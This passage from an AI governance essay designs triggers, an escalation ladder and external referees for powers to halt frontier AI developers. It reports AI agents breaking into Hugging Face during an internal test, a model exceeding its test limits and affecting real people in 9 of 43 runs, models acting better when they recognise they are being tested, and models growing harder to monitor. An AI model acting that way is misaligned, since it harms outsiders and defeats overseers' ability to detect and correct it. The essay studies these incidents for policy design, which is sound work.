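Whether 15 per cent is enough depends on what the holder means to do. Under the earlier decision rule, the holder should act when pB > C + (1 − s)V, where p is the chance of a real emergency. B, the loss averted, is still 100, and V, the value of keeping the power, is still 40. If a hold of a few days causes a loss of 1 and the power survives it 98 times in 100, the holder should impose it whenever p is above about 2 per cent. If a long halt to a flagship model causes a loss of 20 and the power survives it only 7 times in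 10, p must be above 32 per cent. One alarm, which puts p at 15 per cent, therefore justifies the hold but not the halt.

The hold gives the holder time to run a different test, and the second result changes the odds a great deal.

| Evidence | Chance of a real emergency |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 15% |
| One alarm, then a clear result from an independent test of equal quality | 2% |
| Alarms from two independent tests | 77% |
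| Two alarms, when the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 25% |
| One alarm from a test that catches only half of emergencies | 9% |

With these values, imposing a hold and halting only if an independent test agrees is worth about 6 more than doing nothing, while halting at the first alarm is worth about 17 less. Running the same benchmark again on the same model would not be enough, because two alarms prone to the same errors still leave the chance of real danger below the 32 per cent needed to justify a long halt. The last row of the table matters because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

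The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate. The argument also depends on the hold being reversible. A holder can undo a delay to a release within days, but can hardly undo a chief executive's dismissal.

### Four triggers that met a crisis

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges agreed to suspend trading automatically for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points in a day, then about 12 per cent. The index more than tripled over the next decade, so although the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points by 27 October 1997, that was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. Trading halted twice that afternoon, and the market closed early, down about 7 per cent. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the next year. After the "flash crash" of 2010 failed to reach the first threshold, they lowered it from 10 per cent to 7. Trading stopped for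 15 minutes on four days in March 2020. The exchanges reviewed those halts, judged that they had calmed the market, and left the thresholds unchanged.

China's version lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the main index of large companies suspended trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market until the next day. The mechanism closed the market on its first day and again on 7 January, after only about 15 minutes of trading. The securities regulator suspended it that night. The regulator's chairman, Xiao Gang, lost his post the following month. The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which people hurry to sell before a halt traps them and so trigger it. The two thresholds were very close together for a market that had often moved 5 per cent in a day the previous summer. A weakening currency and fear of heavy selling by large shareholders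 also contributed to the sell-off.

A published limit on AI could also act as a magnet, if developers rush to train or release a model before they reach it. AI triggers are also harder to rely on than a share index, because everyone sees the index at the same moment, whereas a developer usually produces the measurements that would trigger a stop order against it.

American bank supervisors have more experience with that difficulty. In the 1980s they let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and in 1991 Congress took away part of the supervisors' discretion. The resulting system, prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five classes by capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, supervisors must normally put it into receivership within 90 days. The system has survived, and supervisors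 who close a bank can cite the law to justify their decision.

But the capital trigger lags, because a bank's capital falls only after the bank has recognised its losses, and by then the money may be gone. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the system had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund and recommended adding an earlier warning sign. IndyMac, a Californian lender, was classed as well capitalised at the end of March 2008 but failed in July, costing the fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general found that a supervisor had let IndyMac keep that classification by counting $18 million received in May as if it had arrived in March. Silicon Valley Bank was also classed as well capitalised when it failed in March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion.

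By contrast, the measurement worked in the European Union's deficit rules. Euro countries had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income or face a sequence of steps ending in fines. By 2003, Portugal had already made painful cuts after breaking the limit, and France and Germany had exceeded it for two years running, with deficits of around 4 per cent. In November, the Commission recommended moving France and Germany to the next step. The move needed the votes of the other finance ministers, who refused and suspended the procedure. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but could not make the ministers vote for the next step, and governments loosened the rules in 2005.

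The ministers were judging colleagues whose help they would need later, and some expected to break the rules themselves. A stop power has the same flaw if a trigger only leads to a fresh vote among people close to the developer. Since 2011 the EU has had a better rule for some penalties, under which the Commission's recommendation stands unless a large majority of governments votes against it. Enforcement was still lenient, and in 2016 the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

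### Triggers that developers wrote for themselves

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more dangerous models if its safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly pair capability thresholds with safeguards.

Some of these triggers have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against its use in making biological and chemical weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took the same precaution for biological risks with its ChatGPT agent that July. This standard is much better than waiting for proof because uncertainty counts against release. Google DeepMind adds a lower "alert" threshold, at which it examines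 a model more closely before the model reaches the critical level. This is a sensible response to a single alarm, which may be false. None of these triggers stopped a product, though, and the companies gave up little by obeying them.

The commitments changed as the models improved. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it said so publicly. In May 2025, eight days before announcing the protections for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it replaced its unilateral promise to pause with a roadmap of goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the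 automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

The companies can fairly say that they were guessing when they wrote their thresholds in 2023, and that American exchanges also improved their circuit breakers by revising them. But the exchanges needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission and mostly made their changes after an event had exposed a fault. A developer needs only its own board's approval and can change a threshold just before its next model reaches it, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or avoiding the threshold.

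Anthropic's newer system does have one feature worth copying. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". Readers can see, for example, that in February the company set a goal for automated testing of its safeguards, due by 1 January 2027, and reported meeting it on 6 October. In the same roadmap, Anthropic promises a separate policy on the pace of development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

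### The dispute over perplexity

A trigger shared by several developers needs a measure that they all accept. The usual proposal is computing power, measured as the total number of calculations in a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours it because it is objective and available early, and because tests for particular dangers miss those that nobody has thought of. The paper accepts that better algorithms make any fixed number out of date, and wants an expert panel to revise it quickly. Stock exchanges had a similar problem when a rising index made their triggers, which were set in points, out of date. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, which has already become a poor measure. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss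 Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens), summed from i = 1 to N

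Here N is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score is better. OpenAI measured its models on its internal code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37 per cent, and a score of 0.69 would be equivalent to 50 per cent.

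Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal is unfinished as a trigger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two men did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

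The proposal has merits. A limit based on loss could take effect early, because a developer learns a model's loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, turns the model into a capable assistant or agent. Unlike computing power, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms. OpenAI published its figures despite the competitive disadvantage.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting Anthropic's own loss curve and objections to using loss as a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so both sides have a stake in the outcome. His strongest evidence against a loss limit comes from OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

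| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart but differ little on OpenAI's curve.

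Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability never outputs it and has infinite perplexity on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Honest scores aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models seem closer to any limit set per token. Measuring per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of that distortion.

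Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

He would add measures of a model's capability after all its training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures come closer to the danger but are harder to turn into a public rule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations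 were also very unsure how to interpret it. A holder could hardly defend a disputed order with evidence like this.

The two yardsticks work better together than either does alone. Loss gives a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum, so a low enough loss should start a hold, but a high loss should never clear a model. If the holder runs two independent tests, each as good as the one in the base-rate example, and acts when either gives an alarm, it catches 99 per cent of emergencies, but an alarm is right only 9 per cent of the time. If it waits for both, it catches 81 per cent and is right 77 per cent of the time. An alarm from either test should therefore be enough for a hold, but a long halt should require alarms from both.

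Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its faults, partly because companies could amend a poor standard once they had one. They worry most that research would continue under the limit and unused improvements would pile up. A thief could then steal those improvements, or they could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ended.

### Drafting a trigger

1. *Describe an event that people can observe.* Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set a useful test for definitions of this sort, that reasonable experts should largely agree on what falls inside them even when companies adapt to avoid them. They also prefer a definition that catches too much to one that catches too little, which is sensible as long as the first response is mild. A count of deaths or dollars, as in some bills in Congress,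 is easy to observe but comes late.
2. *State how much evidence the holder needs.* A short hold could require one credible alarm, and a long halt a second alarm from an independent source. An overdue or incomplete test should count as an alarm, because otherwise a developer can avoid the trigger by not measuring. The text should also name whoever certifies the result.
3. *Attach a response that happens by default.* The first step on the holder's ladder of measures should take effect within a fixed number of hours unless the members vote against it and publish their reasons. The finance ministers of 2003 would have found it harder to protect France and Germany if doing nothing had let the next step go ahead.
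4. *Leave a route for emergencies that nobody foresaw.* The holder should be able to act on a general standard such as serious and immediate danger. Because that route is easier to abuse, it should allow only a short order and require written reasons within a day or two. Afterwards the holder should add a trigger for the new kind of event.
5. *Forbid amendments during an emergency.* A change that weakens a trigger should wait several months before it takes effect. It should never apply to a model already in training, or while an alarm remains unresolved. The holder can tighten a trigger at once for future models.

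If OpenAI had bound itself to suspend an evaluation for three days on credible evidence that agents were acting outside their assigned environment, the clause would have applied on 27 June. Staff linked suspicious activity to the company's own evaluation that day but saw no need to stop it. The clause would at least have forced the company to look into the activity, though three days might not have been long enough to find the message board, and such a clause is much easier to write with hindsight.

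The ban on amendments is the hardest part to defend. China's regulator was right to suspend its circuit breaker after four days, and a rule that kept the harmful mechanism in place for months would have done damage. The drafter can address this by separating the trigger from the response. Nobody may change the threshold during an emergency, but the members may suspend the automatic response for a few days at a time, by a recorded vote and with published reasons. This limits the harm a bad rule can do and keeps the original threshold in place and publicly visible.

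## Escalating in stages

Once a trigger is met, the holder still has to choose how severe the response should be. A holder who can only order a full shutdown will hesitate to do so, and developers will know that. Staged escalation gives the holder milder measures to try first.

### The enforcement pyramid

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite developed the leading theory of staged enforcement in a 1985 book on coal-mine safety. He and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres gave it its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes an inspector who begins with persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the inspector moves on to a warning letter, then a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. Once the firm cooperates, the inspector returns to milder measures. Braithwaite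 draws the sequence as a pyramid because most of the work happens at the bottom, through persuasion.

The theory assumes that most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws, but that some obey only when it is in their interest. Those companies exploit a regulator who relies on persuasion alone, while constant punishment loses the goodwill of the rest and teaches the industry to fight regulation through loopholes. Braithwaite adds that persuasion matters most where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules, as it does in AI.

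His argument about severe penalties is the most useful one for a stop power. Some agencies' only serious penalty is withdrawing a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air. Politicians and the public will accept that only for extraordinary offences, so the threat has little credibility. Suppose that answering a demand for information would cost a developer 10, and that the only penalty for refusing is a shutdown that would cost it 1,000. If the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is 0.5 per cent, refusing costs 5 on average, so it refuses. Now add a hold on the developer's next release, which would cost it only 50 but would be imposed six times in ten. The hold alone makes refusing cost 30 on average, so the developer answers.

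The evidence for the theory is suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group with enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, that hardly ever used them. Braithwaite called these agencies "Benign Big Guns", but accepted that he could not tell from the data whether they achieved more than others. OpenAI's agreement to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, also fits the theory. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* lists later studies as support, including a 2016 review of research on corporate crime, which found that combinations of measures deterred offending better than single ones. That finding supports having several measures, but not necessarily using them in a fixed order.

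### What the critics say

Baldwin and Black (2008) object in *Really responsive regulation* that companies often respond less to the regulator's last action than to competition and their own culture. This may be true of frontier developers, which are racing one another. Baldwin and Black also doubt that a regulator can easily return to persuasion after punishing a firm, and they warn that escalating step by step may be wrong where the risk is catastrophic.

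Braithwaite later narrowed his claim that a fearsome sanction at the final stage pushes conflict down to the earliest stages. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research finding that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds about twice as often as armed struggle, but that it succeeds less often when a violent wing accompanies it. This research applies to stop powers only by analogy, because suspending an AI model is not violence. Still, the 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows that a drastic act can unite people against whoever took it.

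The pyramid also fits emergencies poorly. Braithwaite's inspector escalates because a firm misbehaves, but the holder of a stop power has to respond to danger, and a fully cooperative developer can have a dangerous model. A holder who escalates mainly because a developer has been difficult will seem to be punishing it, a suspicion the June order had already raised. The holder should escalate when the evidence of danger grows, and should treat a refusal as a reason to escalate only when the developer is withholding facts needed to judge the danger or has not carried out a milder measure.

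### A ladder for an AI developer

The ladder below has seven rungs. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, it includes throttling, suspension and shutdown. Throttling means capping how fast or how much people can use a model, or how many agents can run at once. The durations are suggested limits on how long an order should last without a new decision.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Longest duration | Who a false stop harms | Reversibility |
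|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A specific question and a reason for asking it | 3 days for urgent facts, 14 for documents | The developer's staff, who lose time | Nearly complete, unless secrets leak |
| Hold on a release | One credible alarm, or an overdue safety test | 7 days | The developer and waiting customers | High, though a competitor may launch first |
| Limits on certain uses or users | A demonstrated route to harm through that use or group | 30 days | The people cut off, including some doing defensive work | High |
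| Throttling | Signs of harm that grows with the volume of use | 14 days | All users slightly, heavy users badly | High |
| Suspension of one model | Alarms from two independent sources, and reasons why limits would fail | 30 days | Every customer of that model | Moderate: access returns in hours, but some customers do not |
| Halt to training | Two independent alarms about the model in training, or about the security of the site | 30 days | The developer, its staff and investors | Moderate: saved work survives, but time and idle chips cost money |
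| Full shutdown | Strong evidence that the danger extends across models, or that the developer has lost control | 3 days | Everyone who relies on the developer, perhaps including hospitals and network defenders | Low |

A full shutdown has one of the shortest time limits because it harms outsiders immediately. A halt to training can last longer because customers hardly notice it.

The order of the steps is only a rough guide, because the right measure depends on where the danger is. Holding a release, limiting users and suspending a public model all restrict customers' access, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. When the danger is inside the laboratory, the holder of the powers should be able to go straight from demanding information to ordering a halt. The power to halt training should also cover internal tests and internal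 use.

A step is also useless if the developer cannot carry it out, as in June, when a limit on foreign users became a suspension for everyone. Whoever holds the power should find out in advance which limits each developer can apply, and how quickly.

Ireland's data protection regulator has taken steps similar to the lower and upper parts of this ladder to restrict AI training. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The pause lasted nearly a year, and Meta resumed with stronger safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using posts to train its chatbot Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop. Each case concerned only one source of data, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would react to a halt of all its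 training.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took ChatGPT offline in 2023 and then brought it back in stages. Chiara (2025) traces the order to a data breach at OpenAI on 20 March, which the company had publicly confirmed. On 30 March the Garante's president temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

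The president had issued the order alone under an urgency rule. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order gave no reasons for the urgency. The full panel ratified the order on 8 April, which resolved the complaint that only one man had signed it but did not supply the missing reasons.

OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April, and OpenAI asked the Garante to lift the order. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April to restore the service. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object and have errors about them corrected or erased, and ask users their age. The order would lapse once OpenAI had done these things, but the Garante kept the right to act urgently again. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

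After the service was back, OpenAI still had to run a public information campaign by 15 May and submit a plan for checking ages by 31 May. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million for several breaches of privacy law, including failing to carry out the campaign. OpenAI disputed this. If the Garante was right, the company acted quickly on the conditions it had to meet to restore the service but neglected one that was due afterwards.

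On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide the case. European privacy law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator of the country where a company has its European base. The Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante served its charges, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over the file. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites two legal scholars who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The gaming alleged in the headline is unproven, since OpenAI told the court it had set up the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the Italian order.

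The emergency power survived better than the penalty. The Rome case did not concern the 2023 order, and the judge noted that national authorities may still take provisional measures when they must act urgently. The Garante used its power again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and the Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in force. The forum credits the ChatGPT order with changes that OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. But those changes were cheap, and the company lost only one national market for four weeks.

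### California suspends Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 17 August 2023, a week after the state allowed it to charge for rides at any hour, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The next day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, which counts as throttling on the ladder. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

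On 2 October a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service, with immediate effect and no end date. It still allowed testing with a human safety driver. The department's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise's staff had not shown it the dragging when they met on 3 October.

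Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. Whichever version is right, a failure at the lowest stage, supplying information, helped push the company to a much higher one.

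Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later, while the driverless permits were still suspended. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The DMV's power survived easily. Cruise had little public sympathy after the dispute over the video, and passengers could still use its competitor Waymo, so few people had both the wish and the means to resist. But the suspension, though legally reversible, proved permanent in practice. General Motors also blamed the cost and growing competition. Still, if the danger had been a false alarm, lifting the order after a year would have undone very little of the harm. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict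 things like fleet size and operating area instead of imposing a suspension, which suggests that it had found too few options between a request and a ban.

### The steps in the EU's AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act give the European Commission escalating powers over AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Each demand must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Under Article 92, which covers evaluation, the AI Office may appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, according to Lawfare.

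The strongest measures are in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which ranges from a request to comply with basic duties to restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. Withdrawal ends supply, while a recall also reaches copies that customers already have. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of these steps, but it doesn't have to.

The Commission does not have to use the three articles in order. It can take any measure in Article 93 without first asking questions or carrying out an evaluation, except a request to reduce a risk. But EU law generally requires a measure to be proportionate, and a court would surely ask why milder steps were not enough.

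So far the Commission has used only the bottom step. Its first requests, in August, covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

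Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no sign that the Commission has restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the Commission to use the remaining stages of escalation, up to removal from the market.

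The Act's escalating powers may not cover the testing of unreleased models, where the incidents happened. The Act exempts research, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption includes such testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks. Even if they are right, Article 93 does not mention halting a training run or an internal test, so the Commission could take a dangerous model off the European market while the developer kept running it internally.

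### When the danger outruns the ladder

Escalating in stages takes time that an emergency may not allow. If a holder spends three days on each of five rungs, it reaches the sixth after 15 days. By then, a harm that doubles every five days has grown eightfold, and one that doubles daily more than 30,000-fold. A regulator sending questions would not have helped during the July intrusion. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped it on its own without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later.

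The usual reply is that a holder may start at any level, provided that more severe measures require stronger justification. Accounts of the pyramid differ on whether it allows this. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes enforcement that always begins at the bottom, but Braithwaite's later work treats starting there as a presumption that strong reasons can override.

The earlier decision rule helps to show what those reasons should be. Let e be the share of the loss that a measure would avert if the emergency is real. The measure is then worth

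p × e × B − C − (1 − s)V

with B still 100 and V still 40. Suppose that limits on certain uses avert half the loss, with C = 2 and s = 0.95, while suspending the model averts 95 per cent of it, with C = 20 and s = 0.7. Limits are worth imposing once p is above 8 per cent. Suspension beats doing nothing above 34 per cent, but it beats limits only above 62 per cent. A milder measure that works therefore nearly doubles the evidence the holder needs for the severe one.

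If the danger moves so fast that limits would avert only a tenth of the loss, limits are never the best choice, and the threshold for suspension falls back to 34 per cent. So a holder who skips a stage should have to show that the danger is likely enough to justify the measure and that the stage below would fail or come too late. Proof that the danger is grave is not enough, because a milder measure may still deal with it.

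Requiring the holder to give a full justification before acting could cause delay. In the fastest-moving emergencies, the holder should be able to act on a short written finding, with the order lapsing unless full reasons follow within two days. The holder may then treat every emergency as a fast one. A holder who regularly starts at one of the highest stages and later gives thin reasons is misusing the exception, and a published record of the stage at which each intervention began would make this pattern visible.

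### Delay and mobilisation on the lower rungs

A developer can use the early steps to gain time by disputing the scope of a question, answering only half of it, or releasing the model while the holder is still reading the reply. The first step can be slow even without such tactics. The Commission was still assessing replies more than three months after its first requests, though nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic stalled. In Italy, the process from investigation to fine was slow enough for the case to move to another country's regulator. That should not recur under the AI Act, which makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models.

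A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. A late or incomplete answer should by default put the release on hold, as an overdue test would. While a demand is open, the developer should also be barred from releasing the model, deleting its logs or transferring it to another company. These restrictions are a small burden if they last days. If they lasted months, they would be a hold without the evidence that a hold requires, so they should end when the deadline for the holder's own decision passes.

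Early steps also warn everyone who might resist. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft needed five days to defeat the board in 2023, less than the seven-day hold suggested here. But mild measures anger fewer people, and customers who still have their service have no reason to join a fight. The holder can keep that advantage and limit the danger by preparing the next two steps, with draft reasons, before taking the first. It can also keep a demand for information confidential for a few days, while it is still unclear whether there is a problem. Once it restricts anything, it should publish its reasons, because staff and investors will already be hearing the developer's version.

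Delay can suit the holder as well. Each new round of questions lets it look active while postponing a decision that will make enemies. The rules could bar the holder from repeating a measure on the same facts unless it explains in writing what it expects to be different. A developer that cooperates only when a suspension is close, and stops once the threat has gone, should not return to the lowest rung each time. If the same hazard recurs within a year, the holder could start at the rung that worked before.

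## Using external referees

Every step up the ladder needs evidence, and the developer usually holds most of it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the Fable 5 bypass was, and no one both sides trusted had the job of finding out. An external referee could take on that job.

### Three jobs

A referee can establish the facts before an order, certify that those facts meet a published trigger, or review the order afterwards. The time limits below match the durations suggested for the ladder.

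| Job | Question | Time limit | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | What did the model, or its developer, do? | 3 days for a provisional answer | Engineers who already have access to logs, models and staff |
| Certifying a trigger | Do the facts meet the published threshold? | 7 days, the length of a hold | A small technical panel with a stated standard of proof |
| Reviewing the order | Was the holder entitled to act, and was the measure proportionate? | 30 days | Lawyers and technical advisers who had no part in the order |

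No single body should investigate the facts, certify an emergency, and later review whether the emergency was real. A panel that certified an emergency has a reputation to protect when it reviews that decision, and engineers will say less to an investigator who can halt their project.

American aviation separates these jobs. In 1975 Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of the Department of Transportation, because its investigators sometimes had to criticise the department's regulators. The board cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers help with its investigations even though the board may criticise them.

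A referee can also have helped cause the incident it is asked to judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off. AISI published its own incident report in August and has changed the practice. But if a government had suspended Mythos 5 over the incident, AISI could hardly have judged impartially how far its own test was to blame.

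Few people can assess a frontier model, so three separate bodies would compete to hire them. Fact-finders and certifiers could come from the same pool of experts if nobody does both jobs in one case. The reviewers need to be entirely separate, but courts can do part of their work.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on referees' independence comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer.

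Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and kept the old system in one. In the other, they randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

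Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every plant they reported really exceeded the limit, about 56 per cent of the plants they cleared did too, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information.

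Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator could close a plant that seriously broke the rules, which gave plants a reason to make these cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

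The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether assignment, payment or back-checks mattered most. It also concerned smokestack readings, where two competent engineers with the same instrument should get nearly the same result. Evaluators of AI models have no such instrument. But that probably makes the auditor's incentives more important, since a slanted judgement is harder to detect than an invented number.

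### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The most informative of these reviews for someone designing oversight powers is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

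The external reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A clearance that depends on a model's limited capability no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, so a certificate should name the model it covers and give a date.

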